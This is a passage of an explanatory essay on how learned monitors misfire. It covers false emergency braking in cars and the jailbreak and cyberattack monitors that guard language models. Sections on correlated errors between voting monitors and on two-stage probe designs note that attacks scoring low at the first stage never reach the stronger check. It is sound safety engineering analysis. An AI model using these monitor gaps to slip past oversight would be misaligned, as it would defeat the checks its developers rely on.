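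The fourth test depends on the whole system, including any second check. Kramár and colleagues tested a two-stage design in which the probe decides alone when its score is very high or very low and passes uncertain cases to a language model. On the inputs they tested, this improved accuracy with little extra computation. But if an unfamiliar input produces an extreme score because of a lack of data, as in the logistic example, the language model won't check it, even though a second check would be most useful there.

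### Broken sensors and working classifiers

Unlike a faulty sensor, a classifier that misfires may be working exactly as its developers trained it. Road-vehicle standards treat the two separately. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies" and excludes the faults covered by ISO 26262. It applies especially to functions such as emergency intervention systems, which depend on complex sensors and processing to interpret the vehicle's surroundings.

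A functional insufficiency can be a gap in the requirements or a technical limitation (*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2024). It becomes hazardous in particular circumstances, called triggering conditions. An out-of-distribution input can be a triggering condition for a learned monitor.

The boundary between faults and performance limitations is not always clear. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classes a radar amplifier that has lost power as a fault and misleading reflections as a limitation, but a cracked lens that lets in moisture involves both. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that ISO 21448 justifies separating the two because they need different safety measures, but objects that keeping the two sets of work consistent takes extra effort.

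Technicians can expect to clear a fault by replacing a broken sensor with an identical one, but an identical copy of a classifier will give the same wrong score to the same input. A self-test that looks for damaged software will not detect the error either. Developers instead have to retrain the classifier, change its threshold or restrict the inputs on which it can act.

Some conventional systems have this problem too. Neither the fire detector that responds to sunlight nor the Hakuto-R lander's altitude filter was broken. Learned monitors can also have ordinary faults, such as the software bug that turned empty replies into scores.

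A working classifier's misfire is easier to reproduce than a sensor fault. Developers can usually rerun it if they have saved the input and the classifier version, whereas investigators never established why the altimeter on flight 1951 or the data unit on Qantas flight 72 failed.

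## Have learned monitors misfired in this way?

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes when its sensors and software detect an imminent collision, and drivers have reported thousands of cases in which it braked on a clear road. Some AEB systems are learned monitors that interpret camera images with classifiers trained on examples. Others rely on radar, and their software may follow hand-written rules. Manufacturers seldom publish enough detail for an outsider to tell which part caused an error.

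### Complaints about false braking

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects drivers' complaints and investigates patterns in them. It starts with a preliminary evaluation and must complete a deeper engineering analysis before it can demand a recall. The table's figures come from NHTSA's notices and, for the larger Honda investigation, from the trade publication Carrier Management (2024). The Tesla reports concern cruise control and driver assistance, which are separate from AEB.

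| Vehicles | Number | Reports | Crashes reported | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, 2017–2018 | 553,860 | 843 | 14 | Preliminary evaluation opened September 2019 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord, 2017–2022 | About 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | Engineering analysis opened April 2024 |
| Honda Insight and Passport, 2019–2023 | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | Engineering analysis pending in December 2025 |
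| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–2022 | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | Closed without action June 2026 |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz, 2025–2026 | 421,078 | 376 | 4 | Recall May 2026 |

Tesla had 37 reports per 1,000 vehicles, while the others had between 0.9 and 1.6. Most of that gap comes from complaints that owners sent to Tesla. For complaints to the regulator alone, Tesla had 1.7 per 1,000 vehicles, the two Honda groups about 0.4 each and Nissan 0.2.

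Even these figures are a poor guide to how often the cars braked falsely. NHTSA does not verify complaints, many drivers never file one, and publicity encourages others to file. Drivers also have more reason to report a false activation if it led to a crash, so the 1.7% of Nissan reports that alleged a crash probably overstates the chance that a single false activation causes one. Nobody has published the number of miles driven per false activation, which an investigator would need for comparison with a calibrated error rate.

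### Nissan's radar

The Nissan case has the clearest physical trigger. In March 2019 the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, petitioned NHTSA about Rogues that braked with nothing in their path. Nissan was already offering a software update, but the group objected that it was available only during the basic warranty period and that Nissan called it a performance improvement without acknowledging a possible safety problem.

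Nissan told owners in a 2019 letter that its automatic emergency braking system used radar to detect obstacles directly ahead. In a bulletin to dealers, *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Voluntary Service Campaign* (2019), the company attributed false braking to certain railroad crossings and metal overpasses and offered to reprogram the radar and the driver-assistance software. NHTSA opened its investigation two weeks later anyway (*ODI Resume*, 2019). According to *Forward Collision Avoidance*, a copy of the regulator's summary, the investigation aimed to find the cause and frequency of the false braking and to judge whether Nissan's campaign was an adequate response.

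A metal overpass reflects radar, so the sensor was probably working. The system wrongly classified the reflection as an obstacle in the car's path, much as a fire detector can respond to a welder's torch. Nissan's remedy was new software, which fits this explanation because software would not repair a broken radar.

The Nissan case seems to meet three of the four tests for a sensor-like misfire. The system accepted the reflection as valid, the driver could see that the road was clear, and the car braked in response to what its radar had detected. It is less clear whether the input met the fourth test by falling outside the validated range. Overpasses are common, but Nissan blamed only some of them, and its engineers may never have tested the system on overpasses of those shapes. There is no evidence that the software had learned its rule for recognising obstacles from examples. The case therefore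 shows that a perception system can misfire like a faulty sensor, but it is weak evidence about learned monitors.

### Honda's unexplained activations

Honda's cases are harder to classify because nobody has established a cause. By April 2024, NHTSA itself had received 1,294 complaints about the CR-V and Accord, including 31 that alleged a crash and 50 an injury. Honda suggested that some customers did not understand the system's limitations. But many owners said dealers could not reproduce the braking or had told them it was normal.

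Some owners reported repeated activations in the same car. The cause could be a misaligned sensor or a misleading object that the car passes every day, and the two would need different repairs. A dealer could distinguish them by replaying the sensor data recorded just before the car braked. Without that recording, the dealer can only drive the car and try to reproduce the braking.

NHTSA opened the second investigation as a preliminary evaluation in March 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in January 2025. *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002* (2025) lists no recall. For both groups of Hondas, the reports establish what the car did and that it conflicted with what the driver saw on the road, which satisfies only the third of the four tests.

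### Tesla and the missing radar

Tesla's driver-assistance system relies much more clearly on learned perception, because neural networks interpret its camera images. In mid-2021 Tesla stopped using radar alongside the cameras in these car models. Complaints of sudden slowing, which drivers call "phantom braking", began to rise that November. NHTSA had received 99 by the end of the year and 314 by 16 February 2022, when it opened an investigation.

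NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that closed the case, describes a typical complaint. A car on the highway lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, although the driver saw no vehicle ahead in the lane. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is an average deceleration of about 0.34 g. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars neither stopped completely nor left their lanes.

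Many of the complaints mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. An earlier Washington Post analysis, published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022), found that about a third of the slowdowns happened on two-lane roads or highways in situations such as an oncoming truck approaching from a distance. A camera-based system could misclassify a shadow as an object or place a truck in the wrong lane. Both explanations are plausible, but NHTSA's notice and the drivers' accounts do not show what the software detected.

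The missing radar may have mattered. Its removal could have had either of two effects, depending on how the cars had combined the sensors:

- If either sensor could start the braking, as in 1oo2 voting, removing the radar would eliminate its false detections, such as those from metal bridges.
- If the radar had to confirm what the camera detected, as in 2oo2 voting, removing it would let the camera's mistakes through.

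Software that combines sensors usually does something more complicated than take a vote, and a radar that detects nothing may only reduce the system's confidence in the camera. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data "aligned with" the switch to cameras alone. It gave no figures for cars with and without radar and did not conclude that the switch had caused the braking. The timing of the complaints is also weak evidence, because they rose and fell with news coverage and a recall.

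Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 that targeted unexpected slowing. Reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. This suggests software was at least part of the problem, although owners may also have become used to the slowing and stopped reporting it. NHTSA closed the case because it had found no collisions and little demonstrated hazard, but it said that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

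Of all the road cases, this is the most likely to involve a learned classifier acting on its own mistake, but it is a partial match at best. The cars apparently treated the images as valid and braked without a second kind of sensor to contradict them, while the driver could see an empty lane. However, the case may well fail the first test, because shadows on a sunny highway and oncoming trucks are among the most ordinary things a car's camera records, and Tesla's training data almost certainly contained many of them. A particular combination of shadow, road and light might still have been unfamiliar. Without the images and a description of the training data, an investigator cannot distinguish that from an ordinary error on a familiar scene.

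### Hyundai's early braking

Hyundai's recall is a better-documented example of an ordinary error. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), the company said its front-camera software was "conservatively tuned" and could brake for objects ahead earlier than drivers expected. The software took account of speed, the driver's actions and the distance to surrounding vehicles.

Hyundai began investigating in January 2025 after a complaint. Its staff reproduced the early braking in company cars on 19 June and again a week later, then spent months analysing data sent by vehicles and testing revised software on tracks. Hyundai proposed a service campaign in March 2026 and, after feedback from NHTSA, decided on a recall in May. By then it had 376 reports, including four crashes in which a vehicle following closely hit the back of a Hyundai. The crashes allegedly caused four injuries.

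The software was responding to an ordinary input, a vehicle close ahead, which a collision-avoidance system is supposed to detect, but it acted too soon. In trip-system terms, the setpoint was too close to normal operation. The remedy was to adjust the braking time and distance, which may slightly reduce the margin in a real emergency, as the longer delay did on the FMG Nicola's engine.

The four crashes also show a risk that a forward-facing camera cannot measure. Braking early is nearly harmless on an empty road but dangerous when another car is close behind. A system that ignores the traffic behind it has to use the same braking threshold in both situations.

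### Heavy trucks

Whether a vehicle slows or stops can matter more for a heavy truck. *NHTSA*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line, describes an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks that began in May 2023 with 18 complaints of braking without an obstacle. In some cases the truck stopped completely in its lane. The investigation was still active in November 2026.

Truckers who commented on a proposed AEB requirement for heavy vehicles also described false braking caused by the shadows of overpasses and by guardrails on curves. A guardrail on a curve lies straight ahead of the truck, so software that projected a straight path for the truck could predict a collision with it. That would be an error in predicting the truck's path, even if the sensor and any learned classifier were working perfectly. The comments do not show whether this happened.

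### What the US braking standard tests

A US rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), will require automatic emergency braking (AEB) in new cars and light trucks and limits false activation. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* sets out two false-activation tests, both in daylight at 80 km/h. In the first, the car approaches a flat steel plate, 2.4 by 3.7 metres, of the kind used to cover roadworks. In the second, it drives between two stationary test vehicles whose closest front wheels are 4.5 metres apart. Testers run each test both with and without the driver braking.

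The car passes if its automatic braking adds less than 0.25 g to the deceleration from the driver's braking. A car could therefore brake at just under 0.25 g for two seconds, lose about 11 mph, and still pass, although Tesla drivers complained about slowdowns in that range.

The two tests also leave out many of the triggers in the complaints. The standard excludes overhead structures from its test tracks, and most objects within 7.4 metres of the car's path. Runs follow a straight line on a dry, smooth surface without fog or rain, and never towards a low sun. These conditions make the results repeatable, but they exclude the overpasses in the Nissan complaints and the guardrails on curves in the truckers' complaints. A pass shows that the system ignores two known false triggers in good conditions.

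The test also provides very little evidence about rare errors. Each run starts about 111 metres from the plate or the parked vehicles, the distance a car covers in five seconds at 80 km/h. If a car braked falsely at random, on average once every 1,000 km, testers would need about 9,000 runs to expect one false activation. To measure that rate, a manufacturer would have to record a great deal of ordinary driving.

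Another part of the standard requires the system to check itself continuously for malfunctions, including a blocked sensor, and to warn the driver with a light. This would help with a camera covered in mud, but not with a clean camera whose classifier mistakes a shadow for a car, because nothing has malfunctioned.

The standard also forbids manufacturers from letting most drivers switch AEB off, with exceptions such as police vehicles and towing. This stops drivers from disabling the protection, which operators of unreliable alarms often do. It also means that a driver whose car brakes falsely at the same bridge every morning must rely on the manufacturer for a remedy.

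### Braking earlier at higher speeds

FMVSS 127 has far more tests for missed dangers than for false alarms. Cars must avoid stopped, slower and braking vehicles, and pedestrians in daylight and darkness. They must avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 80 km/h without the driver's help, and at up to 100 km/h when the driver brakes.

Higher speeds make false activations harder to avoid. A car that can brake at 0.9 g needs 7 metres to stop from 40 km/h, so it can wait until 0.6 seconds before a collision to brake. From 80 km/h it needs 28 metres and must start braking 1.3 seconds before. In the extra time, a pedestrian may step back or the car ahead may turn off the road, which would make braking unnecessary. The object is also four times as far away, so it fills fewer pixels in the camera's image. To avoid every collision at the higher speed, the system has to act on weaker evidence.

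Manufacturers have objected to these requirements since NHTSA issued the rule in May 2024. According to The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the agency estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, replied that the rule would frustrate drivers, make cars more expensive and do little for safety. In January 2025, the group asked a federal appeals court to review the rule, and the court put the case on hold the following month while the new administration reconsidered the standard.

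On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking (AEB) deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reported that the agency had cited tests of 2025 models in which AEB struggled at high speeds and in low light, while safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. The extension is still a proposal, although some trade publications described it as already decided. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* adds that the proposal includes procedures for checking that a system can detect its own malfunctions. These would strengthen the defence against broken or blocked sensors, but the problems NHTSA cited for the delay were limits on what working systems can perceive.

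### Classifiers that monitor language models

With cars, investigators know that the brakes came on but rarely know what the software detected. In experiments on language models, researchers have the exact text and know how it differs from the calibration data, but they usually score it offline, so a false alarm has no consequences.

The experiments by Tehabsim and colleagues on jailbreak detectors are a good example, because moving from curated prompts to those of real users clearly changes the source of the inputs. One detector's false-alarm rate rose to 27.2% on one language model but only to 11.6% on another. If its true rate on the curated prompts was 5%, the change of prompts caused about 82% of the false alarms on the first model and 57% on the second. If the true rate was 9%, which the small calibration sample could have missed, the shares were about 67% and 22%. Ordinary errors could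 therefore account for most of the false alarms on the second model but only a minority on the first, even though the detector and the prompts were the same.

The text-similarity monitor in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* gives a clearer result. It raised 69 false alarms on one model's new replies and 15 on the other's. Chance errors, even at the highest rate consistent with the monitor's calibration, would explain only about three for each model.

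Both experiments meet the first two tests. They meet the second because the monitors scored the new text without any sign that it was unfamiliar. The other two tests are harder to meet, because the researchers' own labels do not count as contrary evidence available to the system, and the experiments measured only scores and flags, not actions.

Google's probes for Gemini are closer to a real trip system, because a high score can stop the model from answering as usual. Kramár and colleagues found false alarms on long harmless prompts, and these meet the first two tests. In their two-stage design, such an alarm meets the fourth test only if its score is extreme enough to bypass the language model's check. That alarm would closely match flight 1951 if the language model would have recognised the prompt as harmless, because the system would have failed to use a better judgement that was available.

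Other errors do not fit the pattern. For example, one threshold in *AgentDecept* allowed a 2% false-alarm rate on familiar inputs, and a software fault in Leong's experiments produced default scores.

### Rare attacks and unlucky users

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 is a real cyberattack, and that a monitor catches 80% of attacks and flags 0.1% of harmless prompts. In ten million prompts, it would catch 80 of the 100 attacks and flag about 10,000 harmless prompts, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be genuine. This can happen even when every input is familiar, so a large number of wrongly blocked requests is not by itself evidence that a monitor is operating outside the conditions it was calibrated for.

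A better sign is that the false alarms are concentrated in one group of inputs. In the earlier bell-curve example, the tenth of harmless prompts in an unfamiliar language would produce about 86% of false alarms. Someone who sent 20 harmless prompts a day would get a false alarm about once a day in the unfamiliar language, but only about once every 50 days otherwise. The overall rate would match neither group's, so a developer who watched only that figure could miss the problem.

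## Do voting and validity checks work for learned monitors?

A developer can require two monitors to agree before a system blocks a prompt or brakes a car, just as an engineer can require two switches to agree before an engine stops. Requiring agreement prevents a false alarm only if the input that wrongly triggers one monitor does not also trigger the other.

### Voting with correlated errors

Suppose each of two monitors raises false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs. If their errors are independent, both err on 0.01% of those inputs, so requiring agreement cuts false alarms by a factor of 100. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both monitors err is

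p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the false-alarm rate of each. With a correlation of 0.3, this comes to 0.0001 + 0.00297, or about 0.31%. Agreement then cuts false alarms by a factor of only about three. However low p is, the factor cannot exceed 1/ρ, much as the common-cause fraction β limits what voting can do for sensors.

Requiring monitors to agree also makes the system miss more real dangers, as it does with sensors. In the table, each monitor alone misses 20% of attacks, its scores follow bell curves like those in the earlier example, and missed attacks are as correlated between monitors as false alarms are.

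| Arrangement | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1% | 20% |
| Two that must agree, correlation 0.3 | 0.31% | 31% |
| One monitor with a higher threshold | 0.31% | 33% |
| Two that must agree, independent | 0.01% | 36% |
| One monitor with a much higher threshold | 0.01% | 71% |

A second monitor is very valuable if its errors are independent of the first monitor's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, adding the second monitor is hardly better than using a stricter threshold, which takes no extra resources to run.

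Two monitors' errors can be correlated even if nothing connects the monitors, because some inputs are hard for both. In the earlier example, the false-alarm rate was 0.1% on familiar harmless prompts and 5.6% on those in an unfamiliar language, which made up a tenth of all harmless prompts. If two such monitors err independently within each group, both still raise a false alarm on 0.031% of all harmless prompts, about seven times the rate obtained by multiplying their overall false-alarm rates. Nearly all these shared errors are on prompts in the unfamiliar language.

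### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of them agree on. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978. It notes that people have begun experimenting with many versions again because language models have made programs cheap to write.

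The method's promised reliability depends on independently written programs failing on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program.

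The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 tests, and the same University of California program also failed on every one of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together.

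About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. In one case, the programmers had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which they could do by calculating the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make the same mistakes there.

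Voting would still have helped. The published counts imply that a program chosen at random failed on about 700 tests in a million. Three random programs with two-out-of-three voting would have failed on about 37, counting every test on which at least two were wrong as a failure. Voting would therefore have reduced failures by a factor of 19, but the factor would have been more than 600 if the programs had failed independently.

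Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result came from one small problem and might not apply to others. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Some of its proponents criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that must almost never fail, no practical experiment can show that the versions fail independently, because testers would have to wait far too long to see them fail together. Developers of learned monitors can more easily measure shared false alarms, because harmless inputs are plentiful. If two monitors err together on 0.01% of harmless prompts, a million such prompts will produce about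 100 shared errors. Shared misses are harder to measure because real attacks are rare.

### Language models with the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use language models as monitors, and models from different companies might seem independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) by looking at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

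| Question set | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Pairs of models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. The two best models may therefore be less independent than two weaker ones. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

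These percentages can't be used directly in the voting formula, which requires the probability that both models are wrong. They measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Monitors that can only allow or block have just one possible wrong answer in each case, so two that are both wrong always agree.

A third experiment is closer to what a monitor does. Twenty models scored how well job applicants' CVs matched job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues subtracted a human's score from each model's. These differences had a correlation of about 0.65 between models of average accuracy from different companies. Part of this correlation may come from the human scores, because an odd human score makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

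### Which kinds of diversity help

The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), lists ways to make redundant AI systems less alike, such as using different development teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors, hardware and types of AI. The list doesn't include measurements of how much each one helps, and the experimental evidence is thin.

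Knight and Leveson showed that using different teams is not enough to make errors independent. Using models from different companies helps a little. In the Hugging Face data, models from different companies agreed on their errors 6.6 percentage points less often than models from the same company, after allowing for other similarities. In the HELM data, the difference was 2.2 points.

Combining different methods helps in some cases. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) added two scores for spotting unfamiliar images, one based on distance from the training data and the other on the classifier's confidence. For some classifiers, the combination was better than either score alone at spotting close-up images of textures, but it had no clear advantage on two other collections of unfamiliar images.

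Training monitors on different data should help most where one monitor's data have a gap. Suppose the second monitor in the language example had been trained on many prompts in the language unfamiliar to the first, and its false-alarm rate there was also 0.1%. Both monitors would then raise false alarms on the same harmless prompt about 0.0006% of the time, instead of 0.031%. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it assumes the developer knows which language is missing.

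The case for combining different types of sensor is stronger in physical systems. A shadow that looks like an obstacle in a camera image does not reflect radar, and a metal overpass that produces a misleading radar signal may be easy to recognise in an image. Monitors of language models rarely have such separate inputs. One may use the text and another the model's internal activity, but both depend on the same prompt.

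### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A validity check for a learned monitor has to recognise an out-of-distribution input, which is harder than checking whether a current is between 4 and 20 mA. A common method uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the training data while allowing for the data's normal variation. It works on the network's features, the numbers in the layer just before its final answer:

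1. The developer runs the training examples through the network and records their features.
2. For each class, such as "harmless" or "dangerous", the developer calculates the average features, μ. A covariance matrix, Σ, records how much each feature varies and which features tend to rise and fall together.
3. For a new input with features e, the detector calculates the squared distance to each class average, (e − μ) Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)ᵀ, and keeps the smallest.
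4. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the detector rejects the input as unfamiliar. Developers often choose a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

In an example with a single class, two features, a and b, each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The squared distance is (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19. If the features follow bell curves, a threshold of 6 accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

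| Features | Squared distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4.2 | Accepted |
| 2 and −2 | 80 | Rejected |

A range check on each feature would accept both inputs, because 2 and −2 are equally ordinary values. The detector rejects the second input because two features that normally rise together have moved in opposite directions.

### How often the detectors fail

This method is weak because the network learned its features for another purpose. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped. Given one dog and one familiar image, the distance method ranked the dog as less familiar only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Similarly, training a monitor to separate cyberattacks from ordinary prompts does little to teach it what makes an ordinary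 prompt unusual.

Detectors that rely on the classifier's confidence have this problem and others. A photograph of several familiar objects can get a low confidence score because more than one label fits, and an unfamiliar image can get a high score. Across 14 image classifiers, confidence-based detectors with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

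Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar and that a detector performs at about this level. It catches 40 of the unfamiliar inputs and misses 60. It also rejects 495 of the 9,900 familiar inputs, so only about one rejection in 13 is correct. Blocking every rejected input would cause far more false alarms than a monitor calibrated to a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The developer faces the same choice as an engineer with an invalid sensor reading. Sending the input to a second check is usually better than counting the rejection as a vote to block.

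The obvious ways to improve detection have limits too. Larger networks trained on more data separate familiar from unfamiliar images better, but Li and colleagues found that the features of the two overlapped even in the largest network they tested. Training a network to give low-confidence outputs for sample outliers improved detection in most tests, but reduced accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar images. The Bayesian last layer that Kristiadi and colleagues proposed to reduce overconfidence became less useful for detection as the training data grew, because there was less uncertainty about the network's weights.

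### Is unfamiliarity the right thing to detect?

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argued in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would be a poor safety check, because a model can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. They proposed judging detectors instead by how well they catch "out-of-model-scope" inputs, meaning those that the particular model gets wrong.

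One image classifier was right on 93.7% of ordinary test images and 80.4% of the same images after moderate brightening. Suppose it receives 1,000 of each, and a perfect detector rejects every brightened image.

| | Ordinary images (accepted) | Brightened images (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 937 | 804 |
| Wrong answers | 63 | 196 |

The detector stops 196 of the 259 errors (76%) but discards 804 correct answers. It also depends on someone's judgment that this much brightening makes an image unfamiliar, and there is no objective threshold for that.

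Guérin and colleagues simulated perfect detectors of unfamiliar images for two kinds of network and 27 sets of such images. When the images showed kinds of object the network had never learned, every rejection was right, because the network had no correct answer to give. Even so, the detectors usually missed more than 7% of the network's errors, and the missed errors were on familiar images. The detectors did worse when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones. The detector that was best at spotting unfamiliar images was not always the best at catching errors.

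In later work on aircraft landing systems, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes unfamiliarity as at best a rough proxy for error. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the network's internal activity contains the features that its answers depend on, and discarding the answer if it does not. This could catch a confident answer that the network produces for the wrong reasons from a normal-looking image.

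A good reply to Guérin and colleagues, however, is that developers can measure errors only on inputs for which they know the right answer, and they don't have right answers for kinds of input nobody has anticipated. TR 5469 gives a similar reason for detecting unfamiliar inputs, which is that developers usually cannot verify how a model will behave on them. A pressure gauge may still be accurate beyond its calibrated range, but an engineer would not rely on it there without evidence.

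The argument is more convincing as a warning against relying on a single check. A detector of unfamiliar inputs needs another defence to catch errors on familiar ones, just as a range check needs a second sensor to catch false readings that are plausible. Guérin and colleagues are right that developers should measure how many errors the whole arrangement catches, because a high score for spotting unfamiliar images can give a false sense of safety.

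### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of plausible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Suppose a developer has 199 calibration examples with known labels. The classifier scores how badly each example's true label fits, and the developer takes the 190th lowest score as the limit. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is at or below the limit.

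If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of 200 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 190 in 200 chance, or 95%, of being within the limit. This guarantee holds however poor the classifier is, although a poor one will often produce sets that contain every label.

For a monitor with two labels, the set suggests what to do:

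| Labels in the set | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Harmless | Allow |
| Dangerous | Block |
| Both | Send to a second check |
| Neither | Treat the input as invalid |

The guarantee fails if new inputs do not resemble the calibration data. A limit calibrated to exclude the right label 5% of the time would exclude it for 44% of the unfamiliar harmless prompts in the bell-curve example. Conformal prediction doesn't correct overconfidence either. The logistic monitor trained on readings of 0 to 10 would put only "dangerous" in its prediction set for a reading of 40, because it gives that label a probability close to 1.

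The guarantee is also an average over all inputs. If only 1% of inputs are dangerous, a method that never included "dangerous" in its sets would still be right 99% of the time. Developers can avoid this by calibrating a separate limit for each label, but that requires enough examples of real danger.

The same ranking can set the threshold for a distance-based detector. This guarantees how often the detector rejects familiar inputs, but not how many unfamiliar ones it catches.

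### Two-stage monitors

Running a large language model on every prompt takes a lot of compute, so developers can use a monitor that needs less compute to select which prompts go to a stronger one. Google's two-stage design for Gemini relied on the first monitor, a probe, alone when its score was extreme. Developers can better guard against false alarms by blocking a prompt only if the stronger monitor also flags it, however high the first score.

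Suppose ten million prompts include 100 attacks. The lightweight monitor forwards 2% of harmless prompts and 95% of attacks to the strong monitor. The strong monitor, used alone, would block 1% of harmless prompts and 90% of attacks.

| Arrangement | Prompts the strong monitor reads | Harmless prompts blocked | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong monitor alone | 10 million | 100,000 | 90 |
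| Two stages, independent errors | 200,000 | 2,000 | About 86 |
| Two stages, correlated false alarms | 200,000 | 40,000 | About 86 |

In the last row, the strong monitor wrongly confirms 20% of the cheap monitor's false alarms. Together, the two monitors still block fewer harmless prompts than the strong monitor alone, at a fiftieth of the running cost, but they lose most of the benefit of independence. The developer therefore has to test the strong monitor on the prompts that the cheap one flags, because the strong monitor's error rate on ordinary traffic can be misleadingly low.

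The design misses attacks that get a low score at the first stage, because the strong monitor never sees those prompts. Kang and colleagues found that networks can give low scores to unfamiliar inputs. Sending the strong monitor a small random sample of low-scoring prompts would help developers find such gaps, though it would stop few of the attacks.

The second stage also has limited time. A user may not notice a language model pausing for a second, but a car at 80 km/h covers 22 metres in that time. The emergency braking system in the earlier example had to act 1.3 seconds before a collision, so its second check would have to be very fast.

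A system with two stages also needs a safe response for when the stages disagree. Knight and Leveson describe two older systems that compared a pair of programs. On the Airbus A310, a lasting disagreement disconnected the computer control of the slats and flaps, and the crew could land safely using backup procedures. On a Swedish railway, a disagreement turned the signals red. A language model can do something milder than block, such as give a more limited answer or ask what the user wants to do.

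### What standards ask for

TR 5469 takes the view that machine learning does not change the principles of safe system design. It describes three arrangements:

- A monitor detects a possible failure and switches to a simpler backup made without AI, or to a safe state.
- A conventional safety function limits what the AI can do, whatever its output.
- Several AI systems vote.

According to the report, developers should justify how independent an AI-based monitor is of the system it watches, and simple limits on inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data. The report's statistical methods have the same weakness as conformal prediction, because they assume that test data are sufficiently similar to the data in actual use.

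TR 5469 is guidance and sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements on the same subject, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from DIN, Germany's standards body. The third part of TS 22440, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers dangerous behaviour caused by systematic errors or by inadequate output from a working AI system. According to All About Industries' *Creating trust in AI-driven vehicles*, no single metric or test report is enough, so a manufacturer has to combine evidence from the requirements, system design, data and test results with safeguards that work while the car is running and with monitoring after its sale.

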